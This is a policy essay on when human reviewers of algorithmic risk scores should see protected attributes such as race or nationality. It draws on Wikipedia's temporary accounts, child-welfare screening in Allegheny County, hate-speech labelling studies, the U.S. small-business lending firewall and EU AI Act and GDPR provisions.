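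A pilot in two Los Angeles County offices had similarly modest results. The UCLA Pritzker Center's *Beyond Blind Removal* reports that the offices removed fewer children over about five years, but that Black children remained overrepresented. Referrals to the offices also fell in that period, so masking may not have contributed to the drop in removals.

### Temporary accounts on Wikipedia

De Laat wanted to hide from patrollers whether an editor had an account. In November 2025, the English Wikipedia began hiding a different attribute, the IP addresses of unregistered editors. When a person without an account makes an edit, the site now creates a temporary account for that browser, with a name such as "~2025-82295-62". Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025), in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, note that more than 1,000 other wikis had already made the change. It was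 meant to protect editors' privacy and security, not to make patrolling fairer.

Most patrollers can therefore no longer see an unregistered editor's rough location or internet provider, or look up whether the address belongs to a school. Administrators can, and so can editors who have at least 300 edits and six months' membership and apply for the right. About 800 people had access in early 2026, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey*. Another 12,000 or so without access had reverted an edit by a temporary account in a single month.

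The tilde and year at the start of a temporary account's name mark the editor as unregistered as clearly as an IP address did. The Wikimedia Foundation's *IP Masking* records a decision to include temporary accounts in the "Unregistered" filter in the list of recent changes, so patrollers can still choose to see only unregistered editors' changes. The software that scores edits also counts status. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Evaluate the impact of temporary accounts on automoderator*, developers confirm that models which predict reverts treat temporary accounts like other unregistered users. The conditions for de Laat's double counting therefore remain.

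The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* is consistent with this. It compared 18 large wikis in the month before and the month after they introduced temporary accounts in June 2025, and found no significant change in the proportion of unregistered editors' edits that were reverted. This isn't evidence against hiding registration status, because the change left that status visible. At most it suggests that patrollers had not been reverting many edits because of the IP address itself, and one summer month is a short test.

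Blocking changed much more. The share of blocks aimed at IP addresses fell from 46.3 to 20.4 percent, whereas over the same weeks of 2024 it fell from 37.8 to 32.6 percent. The total number of blocks stayed about the same. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* found the same pattern on the English Wikipedia and three other large sites, but did not report on reverts.

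The accounts also change what a patroller knows about an individual. According to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, an account stays with the same browser for up to 90 days, even if the IP address changes, and has its own page for messages. This partly addresses the reader's complaint that warnings to a shared address don't reach the right person. But someone who clears their cookies gets a new account and leaves the old record behind. English Wikipedia editors told the Foundation that patrolling had become harder, and the Foundation's staff began building a tool to show which temporary accounts belong together.

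### Explanations, summaries and the score itself

Software can also reveal a hidden attribute, sometimes through the score alone. When the marketplace's developers calibrated the fraud flag by country, every flagged seller from A scored 50 percent and every flagged seller from B scored 31 percent. Deleting nationality from the screen would not hide it from anyone who had noticed this pattern. A score with many inputs leaks less, though the leak grows as the score depends more on the attribute.

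Many tools also explain a score by listing the facts that raised or lowered it most. If the list includes "registered address: +0.09" and names the neighbourhood, the reviewer can again guess group membership with 72 percent confidence. This can be worse than leaving the file unmasked, because a reviewer with a few seconds per case might never notice an address on the fourth page, but the explanation puts it at the top and marks it as important. If the training data were biased, the facts that moved the score are likely to include proxies for the group.

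Clues also reveal more in combination. The neighbourhood is six times as common in the group as outside it, which raises the odds of membership from 3/7 to 18/7. Suppose the list also includes a payment service that is three times as common in the group, and that the two facts are otherwise unrelated. The odds become 54/7, a probability of 89 percent. A designer who checked each item separately might have judged both harmless.

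A case summary that a language model writes from the full file can also reveal the masked attribute, through a single "she" or a phrase like "recently arrived from Accra." Blind removal meetings have a similar problem, because a caseworker who has met the family chooses which details the committee hears. Even if she leaves out every forbidden word, she can still describe a Black mother and a white mother differently.

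The obvious precaution is to mask the file before the model summarises it, but the model may still infer the attribute from what remains and write the summary accordingly, for example by choosing a pronoun. The check that Walia and colleagues built into bc2 would not help, because it rejects any output that differs too much from the original apart from the expected placeholders, and a summary changes nearly everything. The summariser's developers would have to test it the way the researchers tested police reports, by giving the summaries to people or a model and measuring how often they guess the attribute correctly.

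## When the attribute should be shown, and to whom

Masking an attribute takes work and rarely removes every clue, so an organisation should first ask whether its reviewers are better off without the attribute. Sometimes the attribute may help a reviewer understand the evidence, or adjust for a score that is wrong about a group. And if the organisation doesn't record the attribute at all, nobody can easily check whether reviewers treat the groups alike.

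### When the attribute changes what the evidence means

Whether a word is an insult can depend on who uses it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, point out that some groups have reclaimed slurs against them, which remain offensive when outsiders use them. A moderator who sees only the text may not be able to tell abuse from a greeting between friends.

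Sap and colleagues studied African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. They trained a program on about 25,000 tweets that online workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. It flagged 46 percent of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9 percent of inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white Americans. Anyone who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this gap, because the program classified 94 percent of the AAE tweets and 88 percent of the others correctly.

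The researchers then tested whether people would label tweets differently if they knew more about the writer. Three separate groups of workers labeled the same 1,351 tweets, with five answers per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the text. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, which software had estimated from its words, and read instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the writer's race. The third group's instructions encouraged workers to consider the writer's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" when asked whether an AAE tweet was offensive.

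| | Text only | Dialect shown | Race suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made a statistically significant difference to whether workers thought a tweet could offend anyone, but only the suggestion of race did so for whether it offended them personally. The drops of 9 and 12 percentage points are much larger than the one or two points by which race labels and photographs changed predictions of reoffending. However, the workers also received extra instructions, so the displayed attribute alone did not cause the change.

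The main weakness of this argument is that labeling fewer tweets "offensive" doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. Sap and colleagues had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive. They assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have been lenient because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. A moderator who excuses everything in AAE will also excuse real threats, including threats against other AAE speakers.

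A moderator may also need to know about the dialect but not the writer's race. A platform could send posts in that dialect to moderators who speak it, or attach a note explaining what a phrase usually means. We can't tell from the experiment whether a note would work as well, because race was mentioned in both versions.

The same distinction applies to our marketplace. Suppose an invoice without a tax number is suspicious in one country and normal in another. The reviewer needs to know where the supplier issued the invoice, which may be unrelated to the seller's nationality. Showing nationality instead would be similar to the mistake the Dutch benefits office made when its model used nationality, although the right to childcare benefit depended on lawful residence.

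Reclaimed insults are harder to judge because the writer's identity matters, and a note about language can't replace it. But a platform often has to guess that identity, and a wrong guess could lead reviewers to excuse an abuser or punish a member of the group the insult targets.

### Correcting a score that is itself biased

If the software is wrong about a group, a reviewer who can see who belongs to the group might adjust for the error. Researchers have studied how people correct a score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody there reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, they have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records.

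The first version predicted whether somebody would report the child again if the county didn't investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care if it did. Staff saw the higher of the two scores. The default was to investigate the highest-risk cases, though a supervisor could override it.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone. It found that the tool's decisions would have led to investigations of Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than that of white children, compared with a gap of 9 points when staff decided. County employees then told the researchers that the data contained errors, including identification numbers that caused some children to be mistaken for others. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers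 Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with corrected data.

| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main result held when the data were corrected, but another reversed. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. In the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

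The hypothetical gap also depends on the cut-off. The researchers assumed that if the tool alone decided, every child who scored 15 or more would be investigated. Their figures imply a gap of 11.7 points if only the children whose scores triggered the default had been investigated, and 13.9 points if everyone who scored 10 or more had been. These gaps are all larger than the one staff produced.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county didn't design the tool to work without people. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using records from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, the rate at which staff investigated reports was 11 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Among children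 with the same potential for future maltreatment, the estimated gap was still 8.8 to 10.5 points. The tool reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in how often children were in foster care within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful. But the two sets of findings are compatible. Staff using the tool may have produced a smaller gap than the software would have alone, and a smaller gap than they did before they had it. The table shows a drop of only 0.7 points after the tool arrived, but it covers fewer years and doesn't adjust for other changes.

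Neither comparison shows that seeing a child's race helped staff correct the score, because the researchers didn't vary whether staff could see it. Their findings about how staff disagreed with the tool suggest a different explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that staff considered the whole report and adjusted for the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the research group's summary, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. To this worker, a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today." If Black parents in the county are more likely to have old convictions, ignoring those convictions will narrow the gap without anybody considering race. To do this, the worker needs to know the date of the conviction, but not the parent's race.

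Other research on child protection also suggests that staff use facts the score leaves out. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault gave Allegheny's staff some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, and the researchers found no sign that differences in staff's willingness to follow the tool worsened racial disparities. In the *Better Together* field experiment, teams with access to a score spent more of their discussion on topics that complemented the information the tool used. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4 percent of children in that experiment's setting were Black, so its findings on race rest on a small group.

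Asking reviewers to correct scores for a group also has a practical problem. Suppose the marketplace's score overstates the risk of sellers from country A by ten percentage points. If the marketplace knows this, its developers can subtract ten points from every such score, which is more consistent than asking fifty reviewers to do it in their heads. If it doesn't know the size of the error, the reviewers don't either. One might subtract two points and another thirty, while a third might add ten because they think the score understates the risk.

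Wikipedia's moderators could have made this kind of correction for unregistered editors, whose edits ORES scored too harshly, but they were harsher on those editors instead. The best evidence that showing an attribute can help the people who have it comes from the French trial of anonymous résumés, where recruiters who saw names seem to have made allowances for minority applicants.

Showing the attribute for this purpose therefore makes most sense when an organisation can't fix the score and has evidence that its reviewers make good allowances. For example, the company that sold it the software may refuse to change it, or the law may forbid the software to use the attribute. Otherwise, improving the score is safer, and a score that takes the group into account may also correct reviewers' mistaken beliefs.

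### Recording the attribute without showing it to reviewers

The third argument is that unequal treatment is hard to detect unless somebody records the attribute. An organisation that deletes it can't compare decisions for people from different groups who have the same score, so it may never discover the problem.

Proxies are a poor substitute for the attribute in an audit because they can understate the bias. In the masking example, 72 percent of the sellers in one neighbourhood belonged to a group, compared with 16 percent elsewhere. Suppose reviewers suspend group members 10 percentage points more often than other sellers, and neighbourhood itself has no effect. An auditor who can compare only neighbourhoods will find a gap of 5.6 points (0.72 × 10 − 0.16 × 10) instead of 10.

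This is a good reason to record the attribute, but not to show it to reviewers. The marketplace could store nationality in a separate database under each seller's case number, so that reviewers would see the case without it. Every few months an auditor would match the case numbers, compare decisions for sellers with similar scores, and report totals without identifying individuals. The Dutch student-grant investigation worked similarly, with the national statistics office supplying grouped data on students' origins.

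The arrangement has drawbacks. Somebody has to collect the attribute, the database can leak, and people may suspect that their answers will be used against them. An auditor who finds a gap will also need a record of what reviewers saw to investigate its cause.

### The firewall in American small-business lending

U.S. rules on small-business loans require this separation of roles. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires lenders to collect and report data on credit applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or minorities, partly to help enforce laws against lending discrimination.

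*§ 1002.108 Firewall*, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, bars employees who help decide an application from seeing that applicant's answers to the required questions about minority or female ownership, or about the principal owners' ethnicity, race and sex. The rule covers underwriters, who assess the risk of a loan, anyone who recommends approval or refusal, and members of a loan committee, even those who disagree with its decision. It doesn't cover employees who only collect the answers and pass them on, or those who design the lender's computer systems.

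The exception is broad. A lender can let a decision-maker see applicants' answers if it determines that she "should have access", which means only that her duties may require her to collect, see or use them. It doesn't have to hire more staff or change its systems to avoid giving her access. It can exempt everybody in the same job, such as all its loan officers, but underwriters still can't see the answers unless the lender decides that they should have access too. When it uses the exception, the lender must tell applicants that people deciding on their application may see their answers. If this notice is on the same form as the questions, it has to come first. A small branch where one officer both takes applications and decides on them could therefore comply by giving the notice, without hiding the answers from that officer.

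The barrier also covers only the answers to those questions. An underwriter may still decide on a loan after learning the owner's race through a social connection, or after learning that the business is women-owned while checking whether it qualifies for a government programme. The rule also doesn't hide the owner's name or address, which can serve as proxies for the hidden attributes.

As of December 2026, no lender has to comply with the rule yet. The CFPB issued the first version in 2023, but lawsuits and postponements followed. On 1 May 2026, the CFPB published a narrower version, *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which requires compliance from 1 January 2028. It took effect on 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed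 Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that it keeps the firewall and that lenders must file their first data by 1 June 2029.

The new version applies only to lenders that make at least 1,000 covered loans in each of two consecutive years, up from 100. It counts a business as small if its annual revenue is $1 million or less, down from $5 million. Lenders no longer have to report prices or the reasons for refusing an application, which makes the data less useful for detecting discrimination. Regulators will be able to compare how often a lender approves different groups, but they won't be able to tell from these data whether it charges one group more. The CFPB cautions that the data don't include every legitimate consideration of credit risk, so regulators look at other information before deciding whether a lender broke the law.

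### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants, assesses a person's creditworthiness or helps decide who receives public benefits. The list doesn't mention ordinary content moderation. The developer of a high-risk system must look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

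Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those reviewers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article mentions automation bias as a danger they should be aware of, but not the problem de Laat described, in which a reviewer relies on the score too little, or differently for different groups.

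These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III. The duties start to apply to the remaining high-risk systems in 2028.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes it easier to check for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems. According to the preamble, harmful biases can also result from the actions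 of the organisation using a system. This seems to allow checks on how reviewers use a score, although the article doesn't mention reviewers.

The conditions resemble the separation of roles described above. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must replace names with codes or use similar protections, restrict access to authorised people and document that access. It can't give other parties access to the data, which could rule out using an outside auditor. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends, which could make it difficult to check whether the bias has returned. Article 4a permits the newly included organisations to use such data but doesn't require them to look for bias.

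Nationality, sex and age are not on the list of especially sensitive data, so the marketplace doesn't need Article 4a to audit its decisions by nationality. It still has to follow the ordinary rules on personal data.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for some contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A proposed law would amend the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement had delayed a vote due on 29 June.

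None of these three articles lists what a reviewer may see. Article 4a comes closest, because sensitive data collected to check for bias should not be shown to someone deciding individual cases. The GDPR's more general principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so an organisation should be able to explain why a reviewer needs each item. Anti-discrimination law restricts how the reviewer may use that data.

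Article 22 could be a reason to show more, because human intervention means little if whoever intervenes can't examine the relevant facts. Someone contesting a decision may want to explain, for example, that her papers look unusual because she trained abroad. But she can raise this herself, and the reviewer who hears her appeal can then ask for the documents, so the person who made the original decision didn't necessarily need to know where she came from.

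### A test for each field on the screen

A designer can apply these arguments by asking three questions about every item that a reviewer would see.

An attribute is relevant to a decision if a different value could change the right answer while the rest of the file stayed the same. If it matters only because it hints at another fact, the screen should show that fact instead where possible. For example, an address may matter because several suspended shops used it, in which case the reviewer needs to know about the shops, not the neighbourhood.

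If the score already uses the attribute, a reviewer who also sees it may count it twice. She may still need it for another purpose, as the Dutch benefits officials needed nationality to work out which residence rules applied. In that case, the screen should include a note that the score already accounts for it. If the attribute predicts fraud but isn't in the score, hiding it will make decisions less accurate. The marketplace has to decide whether to accept that loss, though the law may settle the question for a protected attribute.

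A reviewer can record a first judgment before seeing the attribute and the rest of the file, as California's prosecutors do. Alternatively, a colleague can see the attribute in the reviewer's place, for example by checking an identity document and reporting only whether it is valid.

For the marketplace, the answers might look like this:

| Field | Bears on the decision? | Already in the score? | Who should see it, and when? |
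|---|---|---|---|
| Listings and prices | Yes | Partly | Reviewer, from the start |
| Buyers' complaints | Yes | The number, but not the details | Reviewer, from the start, with a note that the score counts them |
| Address | Only if it links the shop to others | Perhaps | Software reports the link; reviewer sees the address if she needs to check it |
| Name and identity document | Only to confirm who the seller is | No | A colleague who checks documents |
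| Nationality | Not in itself | Yes, if developers calibrated the score by country | Auditor |

The same questions apply when an AI company investigates suspected abuse. Suppose software flags an account because its owner asked a chatbot how a piece of malware works. Proof that the owner works for a security firm changes what the request probably means, so the investigator should see that proof. The owner's country may matter for sanctions, but a colleague in the legal department can check that and answer yes or no. The investigator doesn't need the owner's name or photograph to understand the request. The conversations are harder to withhold because the investigator has to read at least some of them, and they may reveal the owner's religion or health. She could begin with the flagged exchange and open others only if she records a reason.

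The decision about whether to show an attribute, and to whom, needs checking again whenever developers change the score. After the Dutch benefits office removed nationality from its model, an official who gave extra weight to "not Dutch" was no longer adding it to a score that already used nationality directly, even if nothing on the screen had changed.
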